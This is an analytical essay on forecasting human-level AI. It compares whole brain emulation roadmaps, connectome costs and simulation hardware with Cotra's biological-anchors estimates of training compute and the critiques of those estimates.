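In December 1997 Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's principles by 2012. He thought a brain-like machine would need fast hardware, the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. He suspected that the brain uses only a few learning rules, perhaps two or three, and that neuroscientists were close to identifying them. He was more worried about the initial structure, because if evolution had given each mental ability its own complicated inborn circuit, programmers would have to copy a huge number of them.

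He argued that they wouldn't, because the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that does most high-level processing, is very adaptable. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part became sensitive to visual features. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues found that people who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. Young children often recover from damage to large areas of cortex because other areas take over. Cortical tissue also looks much the same across regions and across species. If the same tissue can learn to process sight, sound or touch, programmers may need to supply only a general learning mechanism, which would learn the rest from experience.

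Whales and dolphins are a problem for this argument because their cortices are larger than ours but they have no abstract language. Bostrom answered that a simple difference might explain this, such as an inborn drive to learn abstract relationships. He also conceded that some older parts of the brain are irreplaceable. People who lose the hippocampus can't learn new facts, and no other region takes over its function. Programmers may well need to supply only a little inborn structure, but neither this argument nor Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome shows that they will find that structure quickly.

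Bostrom called his fifteen-year estimate "a wild guess". His main support for it was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and its instruments were improving fast. In 2012 neuroscientists could not say which rules the cortex learns by, and they still can't. Programmers did make a breakthrough that year, but they trained their network with backpropagation, which Bostrom had described as biologically unrealistic. His argument about structure has held up better than his date. Very similar artificial networks now learn to handle images, sound and text, which suggests that a general learning system can acquire many abilities without a special circuit for each, though it doesn't show how the cortex learns them.

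### What an emulation has to reproduce

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for the other approach. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but it would probably invent any childhood memory that wasn't in the diary if asked about it. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

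In principle, an emulation needs only a database of the brain's parts and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. In practice, researchers also need some understanding of what the parts do, to decide which data to collect and to check the results.

Whole brain emulation also requires that small details stop mattering at some scale, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old computer by tracking its ones and zeros without modelling the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large movements accurately without simulating the small ones. If the brain has no such scale, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that one exists, and they expect researchers to find it mostly by trial and error. Real brains are noisy, so an emulation only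 has to stay within the range of what the original might have done, without predicting every spike.

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of particular people, since researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would still count as a human-level machine for this estimate, as long as it can learn. Otherwise it would know only what its makers had copied from the scans.

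### From tissue to a running model

Researchers begin by chemically fixing a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and imaging each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that a scan must resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that images of a whole human brain, at about twice that resolution in two of the three directions, would occupy 10²¹ bytes, or a billion terabytes (TB), even after compression.

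Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It also has to find the synapses, recognise cell types and estimate the numbers in the model's equations, such as the strength of each synapse. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about the chemistry that determines how a neuron responds, so researchers also record living neurons and adjust the model until its output matches the recordings, a step called model fitting.

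Finally, a computer runs the equations for all the neurons and synapses together, along with at least a rough simulation of a body.

### The table of levels

How much computing this takes depends on how much detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail but give complete figures only for levels 3 to 10. The last three columns show when they expected $1 million to buy enough memory and enough speed. They made two forecasts for speed, one based on ordinary computers and the other on supercomputers.

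| Level | Finest detail in the model | FLOP/s | Memory, TB | Year for memory | Year for speed, ordinary computers | Year for speed, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | by 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Voltages and ions in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
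| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need details from level 8 or 9. The estimates for levels 4 to 6 range from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold difference. All of them are higher than Carlsmith's 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because a machine can match a brain's abilities without copying its workings.

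Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, which stops at level 9, but the original table continues to 10⁴³. They also quote storage requirements of 5 × 10¹⁵ to 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits, from a separate list of estimates in the roadmap's appendix. The upper figure looks like an arithmetic slip. It is based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. The printed number is exactly 10¹¹ times larger, possibly because the number of neurons was multiplied in twice.

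The table also has two problems. At level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the table lists 10¹⁸. The supercomputer dates are too early for a budget of $1 million. They start from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, the speed of the Roadrunner supercomputer, which cost about $100 million. By the roadmap's own price formula, $1 million bought only 10¹³ FLOP/s that year, so every date in the column should be about seven years later.

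The fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022, three years after the date in the table, and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The forecast for ordinary computers was more accurate. At $30,000 each, $1 million buys 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together do about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers. That is fast enough for level 3 at about the predicted time, but the chips have only 2.6 TB of fast memory in total, and level 3 needs 50 TB. Ordinary memory is much cheaper but can't supply data as fast as the chips can process it.

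### The cost of a wiring diagram

Researchers published the first connectome in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million in all. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has cost roughly $100 per neuron. Several complete connectomes of adult fruit flies now exist. At $100 per neuron, mapping a fly's 140,000 neurons would cost $14 million.

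Mammals are much more expensive, both because they have more neurons and because each neuron takes longer to proofread. Schons reports that a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct the computer's tracing of a fly neuron, but may need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is far larger and has many more branches. He estimates that this proofreading costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so proofreading its whole brain would cost about $70 billion. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, gave a lower estimate of $7 to $21 billion for proofreading, plus $200 to $300 million for the images. It expected the project to take up to 17 years.

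Schons now thinks that researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He relies on three recent advances:

- PATHFINDER, a program from Google, learns what real neurons look like and rejects implausible tracings. It reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.
- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can follow the connections. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which provides some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss.
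- E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, labels neurons with combinations of proteins that act as barcodes, which makes neighbouring neurons easier to tell apart.

An eightyfold saving would cut the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate to between $90 million and $260 million. Reaching Schons's $100 million would therefore require cheaper imaging as well. Elsewhere in the essay, he gives a more cautious estimate for the first mouse connectome, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. He multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 to estimate that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require cutting the cost to about one cent per neuron.

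### The missing recordings

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully determine how they behave. Many settings of a model's parameters can fit the same wiring, and researchers need recordings of living neurons to choose among them.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded the individual spikes of even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings of *C. elegans* last a few minutes and capture about half its neurons if the worm can't move, or less than a third if it can. In mice, researchers can observe about a million neurons at once by making them glow when they are active, but the glow changes too slowly to show individual spikes. A faster method shows individual spikes, but in tens of thousands of neurons at most.

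These gaps are large compared with the rate of progress. Present methods can observe a million neurons 20 times a second, which gives 20 million measurements a second, up from about a thousand with electrodes in the 1980s. Schons estimates that a complete recording would take 200 measurements per neuron per second. Recording a whole mouse brain would therefore take 700 times the present rate, and a human brain almost a million times. Faster cameras alone wouldn't solve the problem, because light penetrates only a short way into brain tissue.

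Critics of brain emulation often point out that researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years, yet nobody has produced a complete emulation of its few hundred neurons, although some models reproduce particular behaviours such as crawling. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow, and its head swings by almost twice its own width every second. Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned in 2008 that its neurons are also very small and hard to study. These difficulties reasonably explain the lack of a complete worm emulation, but they don't strengthen the case for emulating a human brain, which is much harder still to record completely.

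The most complete attempt to combine wiring and recordings uses a zebrafish larva. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In ZAPBench, a test based on the recordings, a model uses 10 seconds of the brain's activity to predict the next 30. The data contain one measurement per second, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can predict single spikes.

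Schons thinks that complete recordings of mammal brains will remain infeasible in the near term, and that researchers will have to infer how neurons behave from their shape and chemistry, an approach he calls speculative. A human emulation probably depends on this approach, so it deserves more attention than the falling price of wiring diagrams. Researchers can test it in flies and fish by comparing the inferences with recordings from a large share of the neurons.

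In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for scanning facilities. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the newer report, instead identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main obstacle.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005, the Swiss university EPFL and IBM launched the Blue Brain project, the best-known attempt to build a brain in a computer. They planned to spend two to three years building an accurate replica of a neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, and to model the whole brain later. The replica would contain 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and up to 10⁸ synapses, and it would run in real time on a computer performing 2.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

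Bostrom calculated that a whole brain at this level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. But scaling up to all 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²⁰, and his figure is closer to what the cortex alone would need. He wrote that success would give hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing power needed for human intelligence.

In 2009 the project's director, Henry Markram, said his team could build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 he and his colleagues published their model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and about 37 million synapses. It reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. But the team had measured only a small fraction of the connections and filled in the rest using general rules. They had also combined data from many rats, so the model did not emulate any particular brain.

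By then Markram had also won support for a much larger programme, the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. The project replaced its leadership and turned mainly to building databases and computing tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023, and Blue Brain in 2024. Neither had simulated a human brain in the detail Markram had promised, so Bostrom's upper bound still lacks the evidence he hoped for.

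Faster computers would have let the team simulate more neurons, but the plan would still have failed because the team would have had to guess most of the connections between them.

### The largest simulations, and the most faithful ones

The largest simulation so far has the same weakness. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, so the run took about ten hours. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which can't show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons have. The simulation showed that a cluster can handle that many simple neurons, but it couldn't show whether they would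 think if connected correctly.

A much smaller model provides better evidence for emulation. Also in 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the real connectome of a fruit fly to model all of its roughly 140,000 neurons. When the researchers stimulated the taste neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the model to the circuits that control feeding, and the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced a grooming response. Its neurons were very simple, so for these circuits the wiring seems to matter more than the details of each cell. This gives some reason to hope that level 4 will be enough. But the model can't learn, fly or court a mate, and most of its neurons were inactive during the feeding test.

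Models of the mouse cover much less of the brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, described the state of the art as models of particular regions, such as one of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about 0.3% of a mouse's neurons. Schons gives 50,000 for a model of the same area, probably because he counts only the neurons modelled in detail. The US National Institutes of Health is paying for a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

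### How much hardware the newer estimates need

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needed to run an emulation by counting the operations in each equation and multiplying by the number of neurons and synapses. The simpler of their two kinds of model treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, runs the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in each, and includes synapses whose strength changes briefly after use. Both update every part about 10,000 times a second.

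By their estimates, one modern GPU could run a worm or a fly, a small cluster could run a mouse, and a human brain would need a cluster on the scale of the largest ones that AI companies own. Schons gives figures for the simplest neurons:

| | FLOP/s | Memory | GPUs, by Schons's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 1 to 2 TB | 20 |
| Human | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 to 3,000 TB | 20,000 |

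A simulation of the human brain running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s could use 10¹⁵ operations per update, or about ten for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. 10,000 H100 chips could do the arithmetic at their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Storing the model would take 12,500 to 37,500 chips, so memory determines how many are needed.

Communication between chips is another bottleneck, and it was the main reason the Fudan simulation ran so slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, over twenty years processing speed grows about 59,000-fold, memory speed 110-fold and link speed 29-fold. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would help, but most of the software that neuroscientists use on GPUs doesn't support this yet.

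Memory is the bottleneck only if simple neuron models are good enough to emulate a brain. Level 5 of the 2008 roadmap, which uses more detailed models, needs 10,000 TB of memory and 10²² FLOP/s. The memory would fit on 125,000 H100s, but the computation would take ten million.

The estimates also leave out some computationally demanding parts, including fitting the model to data, which the researchers found too variable to estimate. They also omit the chemicals that spread through brain tissue, glia, and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. An emulation without these synaptic changes could react to what it sees but couldn't form new memories, so it would fall short of human-level intelligence. Adding the changes would take more memory per synapse and require the learning rules that Bostrom had expected neuroscientists to know by 2012.

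### Published dates

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is detailed enough. They thought emulations of simple mammals would be possible ten to twenty years earlier. They also saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately, but nobody had completed one by 2026.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to account for the uncertainty by generating 100,000 imaginary futures. For each one, his program chose several things at random:

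- the level of detail required, centred on roughly level 5;
- a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a path for the price of computing that eventually levels off;
- a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning begins;
- the time that scanning takes, typically about ten years;
- the time neuroscientists need to interpret the scans, which varies much more.

Brain emulation arrives once computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. In half of the futures where it arrives at all, it does so by 2064, and the middle half of arrival dates fall between 2053 and 2080. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of these futures. Computing power is the last of the three to be ready in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

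In another 20% of the futures, computers never become good enough. Counting these as failures reduces the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, the median date moved only to 2059, but the share of futures without good enough computers rose to 51%, and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck. He warns that the results mostly reflect his own guesses. The model is still useful for showing how much the answer depends on which requirement is met last. Emulations of smaller animals will give years of warning if that requirement is computing power, but if it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already fast enough to run many emulations at once.

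Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows for costs ten times higher, and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which could push a human emulation to the end of the century. His budget assumes that prices keep falling. At today's prices, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

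The Allen Institute also expects an emulation of a fly or zebrafish brain in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades. But its article describes the 2025 report, which one of its scientists, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote, so it is not independent support. Arkhipov and his co-authors know the obstacles better than almost anyone, but they have reasons to be hopeful. They want to attract people and money to a field in which, by their estimate, fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and one of them holds shares in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company.

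### Whether AI will arrive first

Many people who take emulation seriously doubt that it will produce the first human-level machine. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that AI might overtake emulation. They thought emulation had the advantage of a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, and it has not needed brain scans.

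Better AI will also help with emulation. AI already does much of the neuron tracing, and it could help design experiments and fit models. Schons doubts that this will shorten the schedule dramatically, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, where the speed of chemical reactions limits progress. If he is right, a human-level AI built in the next decade or two would come well before the first human emulation.

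Cost would also count against emulation. Schons estimates that simulating one human brain with the simplest model neurons would take 20,000 GPUs. A trained network that did the same work on a few hundred would be far cheaper, so few employers would choose the emulation unless they wanted a copy of a human mind.

Emulation would matter more if trained networks stalled below the human level, because it could still produce human-level machines eventually. This assumes that the brain's details stop mattering below some level that is feasible to simulate, and that researchers can infer how neurons behave without recording them all. Even if both assumptions are true, emulation adds very little to the probability of human-level machines before 2040.

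## Getting the software by training: how much computation it takes

Engineers can also produce the software by training a neural network instead of copying a brain. Almost all of AI's recent progress has come this way. A forecaster who expects training to produce human-level machines has to estimate the total FLOP that training will take, and the brain is a much weaker guide to that total than to the processing speed required.

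### Running a mind and producing one

Training a network takes at least as many FLOP for each second of experience it learns from as running it takes for each second of thought, and the network may need far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. But a company only has to train the network once, and can then run as many copies as its computers allow.

The simplest estimate assumes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person does. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range, then a person's first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, take

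10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

About 120 H100 chips could do this in 100 days at peak speed, and at $30,000 each they would cost less than $4 million. AI companies have spent far more on single training runs without producing a human-level machine. The calculation leaves out the large advantage that evolution gave children by shaping their brains before they began to learn.

### Cotra's formula

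Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known attempt to do better. She defines TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She thinks a single network could do this only if it could replace workers in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of scientific research, so her target is close to human-level machine intelligence. She asks how much computation it would take to train such a network with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, says this approach is appealing because, if computation is the main bottleneck, forecasters can concentrate on something they can measure.

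Her formula for most of the estimates is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOP the network performs per second of its own experience. She uses about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expects human designs to be somewhat less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Judging from existing networks, P should be about F divided by 30, or 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. The network must learn from K × P^α examples. With the values she uses in a worked case, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a network of this size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

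H is the effective horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of the network is doing better than another. If H is one year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the total is

10¹⁶ × (3.2 × 10⁷) × (6.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

Her median for this case is 10³⁸. For shorter horizons, the same arithmetic gives results 7 to 20 times as large as her medians, which she calculated from wide probability distributions for the inputs.

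She also applies the formula to a smaller problem, training a network to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a horizon of one hour. That takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. She therefore wasn't surprised that nobody had done it by 2020. (Her printed sum has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters should be, which would make the answer about twenty times larger, but her result is the correct one.)

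### How long the tasks are

Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and it could be anything from a second to several years. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. Feedback might take a few minutes for a network that handles customer service calls, and years for one that runs a research project.

Her argument for long horizons begins with how slowly networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. The standard training method had not become much more efficient in decades. She therefore thinks a transformative network would need to learn a better method of its own for picking up new skills. Animals acquired this ability through natural selection, in which feedback takes a generation, typically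 months or years. Training might need feedback over similar periods.

She also gives several reasons why shorter horizons might be enough. People can reward a sensible next step without waiting for the final outcome, much as parents praise children for doing homework. A network can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into longer chains. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, and the parts of a task that unfold slowly may be simple to learn. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It played well mainly because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

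Most real training would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of her illustrations, a fraction q of the training examples have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

### The six anchors

She used the formula for three cases with different horizons and for a fourth based on the human genome. Two more estimates take the training total directly from biology.

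| Anchor | What sets the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation of a brain over 32 years, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
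| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor includes a factor of 1,000 because existing systems needed much more experience than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra admits that the factor is somewhat arbitrary. She also reduced the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built a transformative system if AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP were enough. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

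The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact sets of instructions for building brains, not through all possible brains. A network with only one parameter for each of the genome's 750 million bytes would need far fewer training examples. She doubts that researchers could design such a network soon, and finds it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much a large network has to learn over long horizons.

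For the evolution anchor, she assumed that neurons had existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds and that a typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10⁴ FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, the total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Her figure is 10⁴¹, though some later summaries give 10⁴³ or 10⁴⁵. She thinks human engineers should need less computation than evolution did, because natural populations were larger than necessary and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's training took less computation than these animals performed in one second.

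Critics have pointed out that the sum covers animals' brains but not the world they lived in. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates of 10⁴⁵ FLOP for simulating the Earth by a thermodynamic method and 10⁶⁰ for simulating its molecules, plus a factor of up to a million in case evolution on Earth was unusually lucky. These objections make it doubtful that 10⁴¹ is a safe upper limit, but they hardly affect the median date, because the anchor has a weight of only 10% and, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, doesn't reach a 50% chance until about 2090 even if one accepts 10⁴¹.

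The three anchors that require the least computation have a combined weight of 35%, and the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and "none of these" together also have 35%. The median of the whole distribution therefore falls near the medium-horizon anchor, at very roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP.

### From a total to a date

To find out when somebody could afford this much training, Cotra projected three trends. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out her assumptions:

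- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double about every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit suggested by the Manhattan and Apollo projects.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

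A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these combine. The US economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020. After thirty years of growth at 3%, 1% of it would be about $500 billion. A dollar bought at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and twelve halvings of the price would raise that to 4 × 10²⁰. The largest affordable run would then be about 2 × 10³² FLOP. For the medium-horizon anchor, she capped the reduction from better algorithms at a factor of 1,000, which would lower the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The affordable run exceeds that but is much too small for the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

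Her full calculation gave a 46% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050, and her overall median for transformative AI was 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her best guess for 2036 was 18%, with a conservative estimate of 2% and an aggressive one of 45%. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### Whether biology constrains an engineered design

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines*. He argued that the computation evolution used doesn't limit what engineers need, because they can solve the problem in a completely different way. He also expected discoveries that would do more than reduce the computation old methods need by a few times. As an example, he asked whether anybody could have matched a professional Go player using only 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. If better algorithms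 merely save computation at the rate Cotra assumed, the answer should be roughly yes, but in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train deep networks.

Yudkowsky also complained that such estimates always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's estimate fits that pattern exactly. Moravec's dates fit less well, since in 1974 he expected enough hardware within ten years.

Cotra's defence relies on comparisons between human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as solar panels and leaves, or dialysis machines and kidneys. If inventions are usually within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency, the brain gives a rough guide to what a machine needs. Yudkowsky took up the dispute again in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). One respondent defends these comparisons because they seem to work in the few cases where people know the answer, but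 concedes that the written support is weak. The respondent would want a clear rule for choosing what to measure, many more examples, and a check of whether the gap between inventions and nature was the same in 1950 or 2000.

David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026), found another problem. Most of the comparisons don't depend on the state of AI in 2020, so they would have produced nearly the same estimate twenty years earlier or later. But Cotra assumes that the requirement falls as algorithms improve. If it halves every two years, it was about 1,000 times higher in 2000 than in 2020, and those comparisons would not have reflected the difference. Her comparisons may still indicate roughly the right range, but they can't show how far a particular year's algorithms are from the brain.

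Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but defended a weaker use of the method. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the method helps set limits on the date without identifying it. The objection about different designs weakens this claim less, since a more efficient design would only make the date earlier. The limit still depends on the optimistic assumption that the known methods would work with enough computation.

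### How much depends on a few inputs

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that one or two inputs determine the result, however elaborate the calculation looks. He thought the main one was the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford even a very inefficient method. He also noted that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress mostly on one study of image recognition, and had said she spent less time on that forecast than on any other part.

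A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute provides a good test of this objection. Hadshar and the institute put predictions from the tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, into Cotra's spreadsheet and left her training requirements unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
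| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation required halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The median moved by forty years, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly. By 2023, the largest training run had already exceeded their prediction for 2024. They didn't endorse the resulting date. Their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was under 4%, while the spreadsheet produced 35% with their inputs.

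Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that Cotra's result was overconfident because she used single values for important inputs, including the price of computation and algorithmic progress. With his own inputs, the median date for affordable training was 2036. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* also criticizes the single values, but it calls her hardware forecast too optimistic, which would push the date later. Both were right that uncertainty about the inputs should widen the range of dates. Cotra's conservative and aggressive cases partly addressed this uncertainty, but they are separate from her best-guess probabilities.

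David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach of averaging the anchors (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). A weighted average makes sense if the anchors are rival theories and at most one is right. If they are rough measurements of the same quantity, a forecaster should give more weight to the precise ones and end up with a narrower range. Cotra treats them as rival theories, but her weights come from judgement, and no experiment had tested the theories against each other.

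### Davidson's extension and Crox's check

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended the calculation to include AI that speeds up AI research. As systems improve, they do more of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so the next systems arrive sooner. Scott Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

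Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra. Davidson and Cotra had expected effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6 times a year. By Crox's figures it grew 10.7 times a year, because the computation in the largest runs grew 3.6 times and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Davidson and Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, although they ignored the tendency for training runs to last longer. Their main mistake was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year instead of 200%, which accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between the growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

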